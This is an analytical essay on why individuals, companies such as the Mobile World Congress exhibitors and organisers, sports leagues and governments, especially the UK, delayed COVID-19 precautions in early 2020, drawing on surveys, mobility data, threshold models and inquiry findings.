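| Optimistic | about 20 | 7 days | 20 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Middle | 100 | 3.5 days | 300 | 1 in 15,000 |
| Pessimistic | 1,000 | 2 days | 10,000 | 1 in 160 |

Even on the pessimistic guess, the family had less than a 1% chance of catching the virus that week. A household that took the pandemic seriously and didn't care what the neighbours thought could sensibly have bought rice on 2 March and gone to a restaurant that evening. Staying in would also have protected other people by slowing the spread, but a household thinking of its own safety would not have counted that. We would therefore expect people to act privately before they acted visibly, whether or not they feared embarrassment, so the spending records support the social explanation less than they first seem to.

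A fairer test compares two precautions that are useful in the same week, only one of which other people notice. Refusing a handshake and washing your hands afterwards nearly fit this description. Czink, the adviser on handshakes, told the World Economic Forum that she was washing her hands a little more but was still shaking hands. Her reason was that, with 22 confirmed cases in Ontario, it was too soon to be that worried in her community. Embarrassment could also explain her behaviour, and she may have been rationalising, as Yudkowsky says people do, but we can't tell from what she said.

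### Two hosts on one channel

To test whether other people's attitudes changed what individuals did, researchers need to compare people who heard different messages for reasons unrelated to how worried they already were. Fox News viewers in February 2020 came close to meeting this condition. The channel ran the two most watched cable news programmes in the United States, *Tucker Carlson Tonight* and *Hannity*, one after the other, to audiences with similar politics. Tucker Carlson was warning his viewers about the virus by early February, while Sean Hannity played it down and gradually changed his tone from late February onwards.

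Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues (2020), in *Misinformation During a Pandemic*, surveyed 1,045 Fox News viewers aged 55 or over in early April. They asked when each person had first significantly changed their behaviour because of the virus, such as by cancelling travel, keeping a distance from others or washing their hands more. After adjusting for age, income and other viewing habits, they found Hannity's viewers had changed about four days later than other Fox viewers, and Carlson's about three days earlier.

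They also compared counties. Where Hannity's audience was larger relative to Carlson's by one standard deviation (a typical difference between counties), there were about 30% more confirmed cases on 14 March and over 20% more deaths on 28 March. Cautious people might have preferred Carlson, so the researchers looked for differences in viewing unrelated to caution. People watch more television after dark, and the two programmes air an hour apart, so the local time of sunset affects which one Fox viewers are more likely to see. The result held when the researchers used sunset times to isolate these differences. The case counts are weaker evidence than the death counts, because in mid-March they depended heavily on who could get a test.

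So a trusted voice changed when people acted, but this may not have been because Carlson gave them permission, since he also gave them information. He told his viewers that the virus was dangerous and why. As a popular conservative on a conservative channel, he also made it respectable for other conservatives to worry. Viewers got both from the same programme, so the survey can't separate their effects. It also can't compare private with visible precautions, because a single question covered both hand-washing and cancelled trips.

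*Opinions as Facts*, a later paper by the same team (Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues, 2022), gives some reason to think that the information mattered. In its experiments, people had to choose where to look up facts. Across the political spectrum, they chose opinion programmes over straight news, even when the researchers offered them large rewards for learning the facts. If viewers treat a host like Carlson as a source of facts, his warnings influenced them at least partly as evidence.

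Carlson's regular viewers had a month of warnings from a man they trusted, yet on average they changed their behaviour only three days before other Fox viewers. If people had been waiting only for someone they respected to say that worry was acceptable, the gap should have been much larger. The estimate may be too small, since viewers had to recall dates weeks later and many watched both programmes. Still, it suggests that one voice on television was not enough for most people. They may have needed to see the people around them act.

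### Their own judgement or their friends'

Two surveys offer conflicting evidence on this question. Wise, Zbozinek and colleagues (2020), in *Changes in Risk Perception and Self-Reported Protective Behaviour During the First Week of the COVID-19 Pandemic in the United States*, surveyed 1,591 people, some more than once, starting on 11 March. Over those few days, people became more aware of the risk and reported taking more precautions. The best predictor of whether people kept their distance from others and washed their hands was how likely they thought they were to catch the virus. One group saw little risk and took few precautions.

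These results favour the evidence explanation. People who thought they were in danger acted, and those who did not act seem to have been unworried, rather than afraid but too embarrassed to show it. Respondents also tended to rate their own risk as lower than the average American's, which cannot be true of most people and has little to do with looking foolish.

But the survey began on the day WHO called the outbreak a pandemic, and the president declared a national emergency two days later. Anyone who had been waiting for permission now had it, so we would expect people's behaviour to match their beliefs that week even if it hadn't in February. We would have learned more by asking the same people the same questions on 20 February. If a large group had rated their risk as high but done nothing visible about it, that would have been strong evidence for Falkovich.

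Tunçgenç, El Zein and colleagues (2021), in *Social Influence Matters*, asked 6,674 people in more than a hundred countries how closely they followed distancing advice, whether they thought distancing was right, and how much they thought their close circle and fellow citizens were doing it. After the researchers adjusted for the strictness of local rules, people's reported distancing tracked what they believed their friends and family were doing more closely than their own approval of distancing. The behaviour of fellow citizens mattered only to people who felt a strong bond with their country's culture.

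Of all the evidence on individuals, this bears most directly on the idea that people check what others are doing before they act. It also suggests that permission from friends and family counts more than permission from the media. People with worried friends had that permission early, whatever the newspapers were printing, which would explain why Falkovich's circle could prepare in February without much courage. It might also explain why Carlson achieved so little, if his viewers' families were carrying on as usual.

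The survey has two weaknesses as a test of early 2020. First, respondents may resemble their friends without copying them. They reported on their friends' behavior as well as their own, and people who keep their distance may assume that their friends do too. Friends also live in the same places, read the same news and have similar jobs, so they would behave alike to some extent anyway. More important, the survey took place in the spring, after governments had told people to keep apart, when people stood out if they didn't keep their distance. Evidence that people followed their friends in April therefore shows conformity to an existing rule, but doesn't establish that in February people saw a danger and waited for their friends to recognize it first.

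### People moved before the law did

Individuals mostly did not wait for a legal order before cutting back on visits to businesses. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2021) used mobile phone location data to count customer visits to 2.25 million American businesses in the spring of 2020. Visits fell by 60 percentage points. To find out how much of this the lockdowns had caused, they compared businesses of the same kind within one commuting area, where a county or state border left some under an order and others not. The Quad Cities, for example, straddle the Mississippi. Illinois told people on its side of the river to stay at home from 21 March, while Iowa never issued a statewide stay-at-home order.

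Visits fell steeply on both sides of such borders. If orders had driven the fall, visits should have held up on the side without them. Goolsbee and Syverson attribute only 7 of the 60 percentage points to the orders, or about an eighth of the decline. Visits had begun to drop before the orders came in, and customers returned only in modest numbers when states later lifted the orders.

The study also has evidence of people's motives. Visits fell further in counties with more COVID-19 deaths, and people who did go out shifted from large, busy shops to smaller, quieter ones in the same trade. Someone who stays at home only because everyone else does has no reason to prefer the emptier of two shops, so by late March, at least, much of the change came from fear of infection.

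These results don't show that people decided independently of one another. The cross-border comparison isolates only the effect of what differed between the two sides. The effect of anything that reached both sides at once falls into the remaining 53 points, which the paper attributes to individual choice. That includes news of deaths in Italy, the National Basketball Association's suspension of its season on 11 March, the declaration of a national emergency on 13 March, and the sight of neighbours staying in. It also includes part of the effect of the orders themselves. When Illinois closed its restaurants, people in Iowa heard about it and learned that officials were frightened and that nobody would now laugh at them for cancelling dinner. A legal order can therefore work as social permission in places where it has no legal force, and the resulting change in behaviour would appear in the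 phone data as voluntary.

Stover (2020), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 26 March, observed that despite two months of heavy news coverage, many Americans stayed unconcerned until mid-March, when the outbreak began to disrupt their daily lives. If she is right, many of them became worried after their office, their children's school or their basketball team had shut down, and the people who ran those places had to decide whether to close while much of the public was still calm.

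## How did firms and event organisers decide when to cancel?

Mobile World Congress is the telecoms industry's largest annual trade show, and the 2020 edition was due to open in Barcelona on 24 February with more than 100,000 visitors. Its organiser, a trade association called the GSMA, cancelled it on 12 February. Spain had two confirmed cases at the time, and Catalonia had none. The Spanish government, the Catalan government and WHO all saw no need to cancel. The GSMA and the exhibitors who withdrew before it cancelled were acting early, since most large events in Europe and North America continued for weeks longer. The timing of their decisions is also known in unusual detail.

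### Eight days in February

At the end of January the GSMA was telling reporters that the show would proceed as planned, according to Ingham's *How the Coronavirus Killed Mobile World Congress*. The Korean electronics maker LG was the first to withdraw, on 5 February, saying it did not want to expose hundreds of employees to international travel. Ericsson, the Swedish network equipment maker and one of the largest exhibitors, withdrew two days later. Ericsson (2020) praised the GSMA's precautions and acknowledged that the risk might be low, but said it could not guarantee anyone's safety with thousands of visitors a day in its hall.

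By the following Wednesday more than 40 companies had withdrawn. Most of this table comes from a running list in the technology magazine Verdict (2020). The table leaves out a few withdrawals without an exact date, and Fortune (2020) dates Amazon's withdrawal a day earlier.

| Date | Withdrawals | Among them |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 5 February | 1 | LG |
| Friday 7 February | 2 | Ericsson, Nvidia |
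| Monday 10 February | 11 | Amazon, Intel, Sony, NTT Docomo |
| Tuesday 11 February | 13 | AT&T, Cisco, Facebook, Sprint |
| Wednesday 12 February | 9 | Nokia, Vodafone, Deutsche Telekom, BT |

Most of the companies gave the health of staff and customers as their reason, and few claimed that Barcelona was dangerous. CommScope, which makes network cables, thought infection was unlikely but also worried about how a quarantine would affect its business. Nokia had consulted outside experts. Deutsche Telekom's chief executive made the strongest statement, writing that it would be irresponsible to risk a large gathering with so many international guests.

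Health officials were not calling for cancellations. On 7 February the Catalan health minister, Alba Vergés, held a press conference to send what the Government of Catalonia (2020) called a message of calm. All four suspected cases investigated in the region had tested negative. Catalan News' *‘We should not be worried’ says epidemics expert on coronavirus dangers* reported that Antoni Trilla, a Barcelona epidemiologist who spoke alongside her, saw no need to cancel and said Catalans should worry more about flu. On 12 February a WHO spokesman told Rubio, Busvine and Rosemain (2020) of Reuters that there was no evidence of community spread outside China, so WHO was not asking anyone to cancel large gatherings.

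The GSMA had tried to keep exhibitors by adding precautions. On 9 February, GSMA (2020) barred travellers from Hubei, the province around Wuhan, and required anyone else who had been in China to prove they had left at least 14 days before the show. It promised temperature checks and told visitors not to shake hands. A few days later, Recode treated the same advice at an investment firm's door as a curiosity. The GSMA also said that more than 2,800 exhibitors were still coming.

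Three days later the GSMA cancelled the show. Hoffman (2020), in *GSMA Statement on MWC Barcelona 2020 from John Hoffman, CEO GSMA Limited*, acknowledged the "safe and healthy environment in Barcelona" but said "global concern" about the virus had made the show impossible. On 14 February, however, the GSMA's head of marketing told Pressman (2020), in *‘There will be MWC in Barcelona next year’*, that health and safety had decided the matter. She said the group was partly swayed by the European disease agency's advice that large events could help the virus spread.

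When organisers cancelled a Barcelona convention because of the coronavirus outbreak, Spain's government said there were no public health grounds for cancelling, according to La Moncloa's *Government sympathises with those affected* (2020). The Olive Press' *Government slams Barcelona convention organisers after cancellation due to coronavirus outbreak* (2020) reported the health minister's criticism under the words "fear mongering". An organiser that cancelled early could therefore expect a minister to blame it publicly.

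### Ten exhibitors

Only three participants left in one week, then 33 left in the next three days. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Granovetter (1978), offers a possible explanation. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before the benefits of acting outweigh the drawbacks for her. His main example was a riot, in which the chance of arrest falls as the crowd grows.

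Ten exhibitors might have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, where a threshold is the number of others that must withdraw before an exhibitor does. The exhibitor with threshold 0 would withdraw whatever the others did, which would prompt the one with threshold 1 to withdraw, and so on until all ten had withdrawn. If the first exhibitor's threshold were 1 instead of 0, all ten would go to Barcelona, because each would be waiting for at least one other to withdraw first.

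| Thresholds of the ten exhibitors | Average | How many withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 0 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 1 |

Suppose *r* is the share of the group that has acted so far. The share that will have acted after the next round is *F*(*r*), the share whose threshold is *r* or lower. The process stops at the first point where *F*(*r*) = *r*, which can come before everyone has acted. *Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades* (2026) describes ten agents split between low and high thresholds, of whom five act and five never do.

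The three groups in the table are almost equally willing to leave, yet a newspaper would describe the first as a panic and the second as calm. Granovetter warns that we can't work out what individuals wanted from what the group did. We therefore can't tell how many firms had become frightened from how many withdrew from Barcelona, whether that was none or forty.

The second row makes a group look more fragile than it probably is. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020), people sometimes act before their threshold is met, or fail to act after it is. A person with threshold *T* acts with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>*m*(*T* − *L*)</sup>), where *L* is the percentage of the group already acting and a smaller *m* means more randomness. With *m* at 0.2, the less random of the paper's two main settings, there would be about a 24% chance in each round that at least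 one of the ten exhibitors in the second row left anyway. In a real industry with dozens of nervous firms, one would leave before long.

### Following each other or following the news

Much of the Barcelona sequence looks like a cascade, because the withdrawals sped up while almost nothing changed in Barcelona itself. On 7 February, Axios' *Ericsson pulls out of Mobile World Congress amid virus concerns* (2020) had already raised the question of whether other companies would follow. Cisco had said it would attend, then reversed itself on 11 February. The companies' announcements also used similar wording. Ericsson's chief executive had said this was not a decision the company had taken lightly, and Ingham notes that the phrase became a catchphrase of later announcements. BT's statement, as quoted by Verdict, repeats AT&T's from the day before almost word for word.

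Ericsson's wording let other companies withdraw without contradicting the health authorities or admitting to fear, because they only had to say that they couldn't guarantee safety. Withdrawing early came to carry so little stigma that, according to Ingham, little-known brands used the announcement to get attention.

But firms can also follow each other for reasons other than embarrassment. Exhibitors go to a trade show to meet customers. Nokia sells equipment to companies like Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and BT, and all four pulled out on the same day. Each withdrawal made the show less useful to those still planning to attend, so a manager who feared neither the virus nor her peers could still conclude that the trip was no longer worth the money. Granovetter's thresholds fit this explanation as well as embarrassment, because they describe when people act but not why.

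Firms may also have withdrawn at the same time because they were reacting to the same news. Granovetter cites Max Weber's example of people on a street who all put up their umbrellas when it starts to rain. China's death toll rose from 132 on 29 January to more than 1,100 on 12 February, passing the SARS total on 9 February, the day before the first rush of withdrawals. The virus had reached about two dozen countries. The rush also came on a Monday, when managers who had each decided over the weekend, without consulting anyone, would have announced their decisions. Everyone also had the same deadline for shipping equipment and flying out staff.

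One company's decision helps a little to separate these causes. On 12 February the chipmaker STMicroelectronics withdrew from both Mobile World Congress and Embedded World, an electronics fair in Nuremberg due to start on 25 February. Other exhibitors' withdrawals from Barcelona gave it no reason to skip Nuremberg, so either the news about the virus or the new respectability of cancelling must have influenced its decision. Embedded World went ahead, although its organisers had the same news about the virus as the GSMA. Mobile World Congress was riskier, because it was far larger and normally drew 5,000 to 6,000 people from China, but it had also lost its most important exhibitors.

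The simple model fails because it gives every exhibitor equal influence. The companies on Verdict's list were fewer than 2% of the 2,800 exhibitors, so on that assumption the cascade would barely have begun. Granovetter allows for unequal influence. Suppose someone will join a riot once half the crowd has, and 48 people out of 100 are rioting. He stays out if he counts everyone equally. But if he knows 20 people in the crowd, 15 of whom are rioting, and gives friends double weight, he perceives 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins in. At Barcelona, a few network operators and their suppliers had the most influence. Huawei, one of the most influential, planned to attend until the very end and was having at-risk staff isolate themselves in advance. The GSMA cancelled the show when the big European members left.

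Other firms' decisions had little influence on the first three withdrawals, and the evidence explanation accounts for them well enough. The withdrawals of 11 and 12 February probably depended heavily on earlier ones. We can't tell from the dates how much of that influence came from permission and how much from the shrinking value of the show.

### Who pays when an organiser cancels

Exhibitors could withdraw from Mobile World Congress fairly cheaply. Sony moved its press conference to YouTube, and Ericsson planned to take its demonstrations to customers in their own countries. Cancelling would cost the GSMA, which organised the event, much more, and its insurance gave it a reason to wait even if it wasn't afraid to cancel.

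Binnie's (2020) *Coronvirus Led to Cancellation of Telecoms Meeting, but Insurance Cover Is Excluded* reports that the standard cover the GSMA took out for exhibitors excluded communicable disease unless health authorities restricted travel. Before the GSMA cancelled, Edel Ryan of the insurance broker Marsh JLT Specialty told Reuters that where there was no ban and businesses made their own commercial decision, "I cannot see the market paying out". The GSMA's own position was similar to the exhibitors', and M&IT's *Mobile World Congress cancelled over coronavirus concerns* warned that the organiser might have to bear the entire cost unless Spain declared a health emergency.

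Spanish health authorities refused to declare Mobile World Congress a public health risk, despite the behind-the-scenes pressure mentioned in the Business Standard's *Spanish health authorities say no reason to cancel Mobile World Congress*. Such a declaration might have triggered a payout. Ingham cites reports that the GSMA itself was lobbying for an emergency declaration.

Waiting can be rational even for an organiser who is sure the danger is real. Suppose an official ban would trigger a $100 million insurance payout, and there is a 10% chance of a ban in the next week. Waiting that week is then worth $10 million on average, minus the cost of the delay. An organiser who waits looks timid to outsiders, and one who publicly calls the show unsafe may only be giving up the payout.

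This partly supports the capacity explanation. If insurance had been the main obstacle, the GSMA would probably have held out until the authorities banned the show or it opened. Instead, it cancelled without a ban, five days after Ericsson withdrew. The lack of cover may have delayed the decision by a few days, until the departures made going ahead look worse than paying the costs of cancelling. At the press conference afterwards, the GSMA's director general called it "a force majeure situation", a legal term for events outside a company's control that excuse it from its contracts, and said nobody could insure their way out of one. Hoffman's statement the night before had said that circumstances made the show "impossible", which fits that legal argument better than saying the GSMA had chosen to cancel.

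Cancelling the Barcelona show hurt many people who had no say in the decision. One small exhibitor, which made electronic collars for sheep, told Fortune (2020) that the show had been very important to it. Busvine put the loss to Barcelona's economy at $500 million. The mayor and the ministers who insisted that there was no reason to cancel had that loss to consider as well as the virus.

### Offices, a festival and two basketball leagues

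Four American decisions in March make it easier to see how much depended on who had to decide and who had to pay.

| Decision | Who decided | Immediate trigger | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology firms send staff home, 2–10 March | Company managers | Local spread and advice from health officials | The firms, lightly, and businesses near their offices |
| South by Southwest, 6 March | The mayor of Austin | A local disaster declaration, after sponsors withdrew | The organiser, its staff, ticket-holders and local businesses |
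| Ivy League basketball tournaments, 10 March | The presidents of eight universities | Spread of the virus, as campuses began to close | Mainly the players |
| NBA season, 11 March | The league's commissioner | A player's positive test | Team owners, players and arena workers |

Sending office staff home was the easiest of the four. Twitter encouraged its employees around the world to work from home on 2 March, before San Francisco, its home city, had confirmed a case. Microsoft and Amazon did the same for their Seattle offices on 4 March, when health officials there recommended it. Nearly all the known American deaths had been in that area. Google followed for North America on 10 March. These companies had laptops, video calls and work that people could do anywhere, and they needed no legal permission. Amazon's warehouse workers could not pack boxes from home. The capacity explanation therefore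 accounts well for the difference between a software company and a warehouse or a restaurant.

Having laptops doesn't explain why Microsoft acted in early March, because it had the same laptops in January. The simplest explanation is that the virus was by then known to be spreading near the office, which is when a firm responding to evidence would be expected to act. Twitter is harder to explain this way because it acted before its neighbours and in offices with no local outbreak. However, many people in its city and industry were already worried, so it risked less by seeming alarmist.

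South by Southwest, a film, music and technology festival in Austin, Texas, was due to open on 13 March. Twitter, Facebook, Intel, Amazon, Apple and Netflix pulled out, as companies had in Barcelona, and tens of thousands of people signed a petition to cancel the festival. On 4 March Austin's health officials said they had no evidence that closing it would make the city safer. Two days later, although the city still had no confirmed cases, the mayor declared a local disaster and ordered the cancellation. The organisers said they would follow the city's directions.

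The organisers said afterwards that the festival's insurance didn't cover disease, which suggests they weren't waiting for a cancellation order so that insurers would pay. They laid off about a third of their staff within days and offered ticket-holders a place in a later year instead of a refund. An order still helps an organiser without such cover, because contracts with venues and suppliers are much easier to get out of when the city has made the event illegal. It also spares the organiser the blame for cancelling. Either motive could have led the organisers to wait, and their public statements don't show which mattered more.

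The Ivy League, a group of eight old universities in the north-eastern United States, called off its men's and women's basketball tournaments three days before they were due to start. The decision was easier for its presidents than for most organisers. They were already deciding whether to empty their campuses, so cancelling a basketball tournament was a small addition, and they had less television money to lose than the big sporting universities. Harvard, the host, told its students to move out that same day. The players lost their chance to qualify for the national championship through the tournaments, because the league gave the places to the teams that had finished top in the regular season. They started a petition for the games to go ahead, pointing out that other leagues were still playing. Two days later, other leagues cancelled their tournaments too.

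The National Basketball Association had far more money at stake. On 11 March its team owners were discussing whether to play without spectators. That evening a Utah Jazz player, Rudy Gobert, tested positive just before a game in Oklahoma City, and the league suspended its season within hours. Two days earlier Gobert had jokingly touched all the reporters' microphones at a press conference, which suggests how precautions looked to some players that week. The league's contract with its players allowed it to cut their pay for games lost to an epidemic, so the owners did not have to carry the whole loss. But they had had that protection all season without stopping play. They stopped after the positive test because Gobert's team-mates and recent opponents might be infected, and the league could hardly have sent them out to play the next night.

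The other sports' decisions are harder to explain by evidence alone. The United States already had more than 1,000 known cases, and one more was little evidence of how common the virus was. Yet on 12 March the big college leagues stopped their tournaments, professional ice hockey and football (soccer) suspended their seasons, and the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which runs college sport, cancelled its national basketball championships. The day before, it had planned to hold them without spectators. The NCAA had cancellation insurance, which later paid it about $270 million, so a lack of cover is a poor explanation for the delay. Its officials did learn from Gobert's case that an infected player could shut down a team overnight. They also saw that the richest basketball league in the world had stopped and that few people were ridiculing it. An organiser that carried on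 after 11 March and then had an outbreak among its players would have had to explain why it had not stopped when the NBA did.

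## Why did governments that had the warnings wait?

On 30 January 2020, the head of WHO, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared a "public health emergency of international concern". This was WHO's highest formal alert at the time under the International Health Regulations, the treaty under which countries report outbreaks to WHO. Most governments changed little in response. On 11 March, Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic. The word had no legal force, and the Regulations did not use it at the time, yet many governments closed schools and banned gatherings within days.

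### Two alarms

At the request of its member states, WHO later set up the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response to review how the world had handled the outbreak. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, led it. Its thirteen members included Zhong Nanshan, who had announced in January 2020 that the virus was spreading between people. The panel published its findings in *COVID-19* (2021).

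The Panel criticized WHO's warning as well as the governments that ignored it. WHO's committee of outside experts met on 22 and 23 January and split over whether to recommend declaring an emergency, though the Panel thought the outbreak probably met the criteria by then. A week later the committee agreed to recommend a declaration. It said countries could still interrupt the spread if they found and isolated cases early, traced contacts and kept people apart. But while calling for these strong measures, it advised against travel restrictions, the measure many governments were considering.

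The Panel gave two reasons why most countries then did so little in February, and neither involved embarrassment. First, these countries did not sufficiently appreciate the threat or know how to respond. Second, because nobody could be sure how serious the consequences would be, "wait and see" seemed less burdensome than acting. The first reason combines the evidence explanation with part of the capacity explanation. The second is close to the decision explanation, because governments were treating uncertainty as a reason to hold off.

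Waiting makes sense when it brings better information and does little harm. But an unchecked outbreak that doubles every six days grows 32-fold in a month, so a government that waited until March for certainty let the outbreak grow much larger. It also could not expect much certainty without enough tests to find the virus.

The two announcements are a rough test of Yudkowsky's idea that an alarm works by making it acceptable to leave. The 30 January declaration was public and came from the right authority, but few people outside health ministries knew it was WHO's highest level of alert. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response thought that even governments had not understood this, and described a growing clamour during February for WHO to use the word "pandemic". WHO had also declared five such emergencies since 2009, for swine flu, polio, Zika and two outbreaks of Ebola,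 and rich countries had carried on with ordinary life through all of them. A health minister who understood the declaration could still expect her colleagues to dismiss it. Whatever its legal standing, the declaration gave governments only weak social permission to act, so its failure doesn't refute Yudkowsky.

On 26 February, Tedros told reporters that using the word "pandemic" carelessly had no practical benefit and could spread unjustified fear or suggest that containment had failed. WHO had called swine flu a pandemic in 2009, and after that outbreak proved milder than feared, members of the Council of Europe's assembly accused it of causing an unjustified scare. That experience might well have made WHO hesitant to raise the alarm again, but it is not known whether this was why Tedros held back.

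When WHO called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, it said it was alarmed by the inaction as well as the spread. Many governments then acted, but by that date there were also 118,000 reported cases in 114 countries, and Italy had extended its lockdown nationwide two days earlier. The journalist Jason Gale quotes Clark as saying that some governments did more only when their intensive-care beds began to fill. Those governments may have been waiting for proof at home, or for a situation in which nobody could accuse them of overreacting, and we cannot tell which from the timing.

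The word "pandemic" may have mattered less than the timing of government responses implies. Italy locked down before the World Health Organization used the word for COVID-19, and the United Kingdom kept its schools open for another nine days afterward.

### February in Britain

The British government's delay is unusually well documented because the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the retired judge Heather Hallett, could compel witnesses to testify and hand over notebooks and private messages. Her report on political decisions, *Module 2 Report*, came out on 20 November 2025. In her statement on its publication, Hallett called the response of the country's four governments "too little, too late" and February 2020 "a lost month", the phrase the Panel had used about the world.

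Warnings reached the centre of government early, but politicians were slower to respond. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which brings outside scientists together to advise ministers in a crisis, first met about the virus on 22 January (Hallett 2025, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*). According to the report's executive summary, reproduced in full in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), the prime minister, Boris Johnson, did not chair a meeting of the emergency committee COBR until 2 March. Neither COBR nor the Cabinet met during the mid-February school holiday. Ministers treated the virus mainly as a matter for the health department.

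The devolved governments in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland did no better. The Welsh Cabinet first discussed the virus on 25 February. That same week, ministers in Edinburgh and Belfast were still discussing it under "any other business". The first minister of Wales, Mark Drakeford, went to St David's Day celebrations in Brussels and missed the Cabinet meeting of 4 March, days after doctors had found the first Welsh case. Hallett thought all three governments had relied too much on London to lead. They may have assumed that a larger government with more scientists would notice if something was wrong, much as the students in the smoke-filled room were reassured by one another's calm.

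By her account, ministers knew how bad the epidemic might become but failed to see that the worst case was becoming more likely. Advisers had told them that in the "reasonable worst case" up to 80% of the population would catch the virus. In a country of about 67 million, that is 54 million infections, or around 375,000 deaths at the 0.7% fatality rate that the WHO-China mission found outside Wuhan.

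The phrase "reasonable worst case" may have contributed to the mistake. A reasonable worst case gives departments a severe but plausible scenario to prepare for, with no probability attached. Someone weighing the downsides of a precaution against the chance of disaster needs that probability, and needs to know when it rises from, say, 5% to 50%. With only a label that stays the same from January to March, it is easy to assume the scenario probably won't happen. This is some of the best evidence for the decision explanation, because the decision-makers had seen the catastrophic figure and did not act on it.

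The British government also believed that the country was ready. The Cabinet Office and the health department had assured Johnson that pandemic planning was robust, and few people in government doubted it. In 2019 an international index of preparedness had ranked the UK second, behind the United States. According to Johnson's chief adviser, Dominic Cummings, a senior official came into the prime minister's office on the evening of 13 March and reported that a colleague had just discovered there was no plan. A minister who trusted the plan would have had no reason to be alarmed by news of a virus, and so no alarm to hide for the sake of appearances.

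Ministers also could not see the epidemic growing. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* blames limited testing and poor surveillance for their failure to grasp how far the virus had spread undetected. When the government published its first action plan on 3 March, the official count was 39 cases. The plan was to contain the virus first and slow it later, but Hallett judged that containment had already failed. About ten days later, the authorities stopped testing people in the community because laboratories could not keep up. The lack of laboratory capacity therefore left ministers with less evidence. This does not fully excuse them, because they knew that the country was testing few people and could have inferred that 39 was far too low.

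Johnson's own optimism that the virus would amount to nothing also mattered. Earlier infectious diseases in Britain had made him sceptical, and many voters shared that scepticism. In interviews before the pandemic, members of the British public had described swine flu as a case of crying wolf, which the government and the media had blown out of proportion. Johnson's scepticism was a poor basis for ignoring a small chance of a very large disaster, though it can be read as a reasonable use of past experience, since most scares come to nothing.

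### What the scientists told ministers

Johnson mostly followed his scientific advisers, who were not recommending a lockdown. In early March, SAGE advised holding restrictions back until the epidemic was nearer its peak. *UK PM Johnson listened to his scientists about coronavirus*, an investigation published in Dawn and other newspapers, found that for more than two months the scientists did not clearly convey their worsening fears to the government or the public. The official risk level stayed at "moderate" until 12 March. John Edmunds, an epidemic modeller who advised the government and had called for a higher level, said that a small group in the middle had realised what was likely to happen.

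It is harder to establish why some of them did not speak more plainly. Jeremy Farrar, then head of the medical charity Wellcome, offers one clue in a memoir extract published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). Farrar wrote that when he warned Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, about the virus in January, Vallance took him seriously because he knew Farrar would not overplay something trivial. He also wrote that people in global health can be slightly weary, as though they have seen it all before.

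A scientist in that world depends on a reputation for not raising false alarms. That reputation lets Farrar be heard when he raises one, but the need to protect it gives everyone else a reason to wait until they are sure. Falkovich described something similar, though the scientist is protecting her usefulness as well as her pride. An adviser who had raised a false alarm over swine flu might have had less influence in 2020.

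Ministers and scientists may also have been waiting for each other, which could cause delay even if nobody feared ridicule. Ministers said repeatedly that they were "following the science", which implied that scientists would be the ones to propose drastic measures. But SAGE only gives advice, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that ministers had never given it clear objectives. Scientists who thought a lockdown politically impossible had little reason to study one, and ministers could then assume it was unnecessary because no scientist had proposed it.

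### Behavioural fatigue

One argument for delaying restrictions was that people might tire of them if the government introduced them too early, and the measures would then be less effective when the epidemic peaked and the country needed them most. Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, made this argument at a press conference on 9 March. The idea became known as "behavioural fatigue".

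Suppose people will tolerate strict measures for only twelve weeks, and the epidemic will peak ten weeks from now. Restrictions that start today would end two weeks after the peak, with many people still susceptible. Restrictions that start in week five would last until week seventeen and cover the whole period when hospitals are fullest, so waiting would save lives under these assumptions.

The plan depended on two numbers that nobody knew. One was the twelve-week limit, which also had to stay fixed however frightened people became. The other was the date of the peak, and with so little testing SAGE was unsure how far the epidemic had progressed. If there were four times as many infections as estimated, the epidemic would be two doublings further along. By 23 March SAGE put the doubling time at three to four days, so that error would bring every later stage forward by six to eight days.

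The origin of the theory of behavioural fatigue is still unclear. Newspapers traced it to the Behavioural Insights Team, or "nudge unit", which began inside the government. The team has since said that decisions based on behavioural fatigue were at odds with behavioural science. SAGE had its own group of behavioural scientists, SPI-B. James Rubin, a psychologist at King's College London, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that it was set up in mid-February. Several SPI-B members have denied that the idea was theirs. Hallett attributes the concern to Whitty and Vallance and writes that it "had no grounding in behavioural science", according to East Devon Watch's text of her executive summary. She also found that several teams were advising on behaviour at once, and that nobody was clearly accountable for the advice on fatigue.

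Pagel recalls in *How the government failed on behavioural science during the pandemic* that hundreds of behavioural scientists quickly signed an open letter questioning the evidence for using fatigue as a reason to delay. They objected mainly that nobody had shown people would tire of rules fast enough to justify the risk of waiting.

In a witness statement that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) published, the social psychologist Stephen Reicher linked the delay to a more basic mistake, the belief that the public is bad at handling complexity and probability, especially in a crisis. Ministers and officials who believe this come to see the public as part of the problem, so they try to steer people instead of telling them plainly what is happening and asking for their help.

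Pagel is more cautious than some critics about how much harm the behavioural fatigue theory did. She doubts that it alone accounts for the deaths from delay, because SAGE recommended a lockdown no more than a week before one began on 23 March. The Inquiry estimated that a single week's delay led to about 23,000 deaths in England. Pagel thinks the theory probably kept the government from seriously considering a lockdown until late, but that nobody can know whether better behavioural advice would have changed the date.

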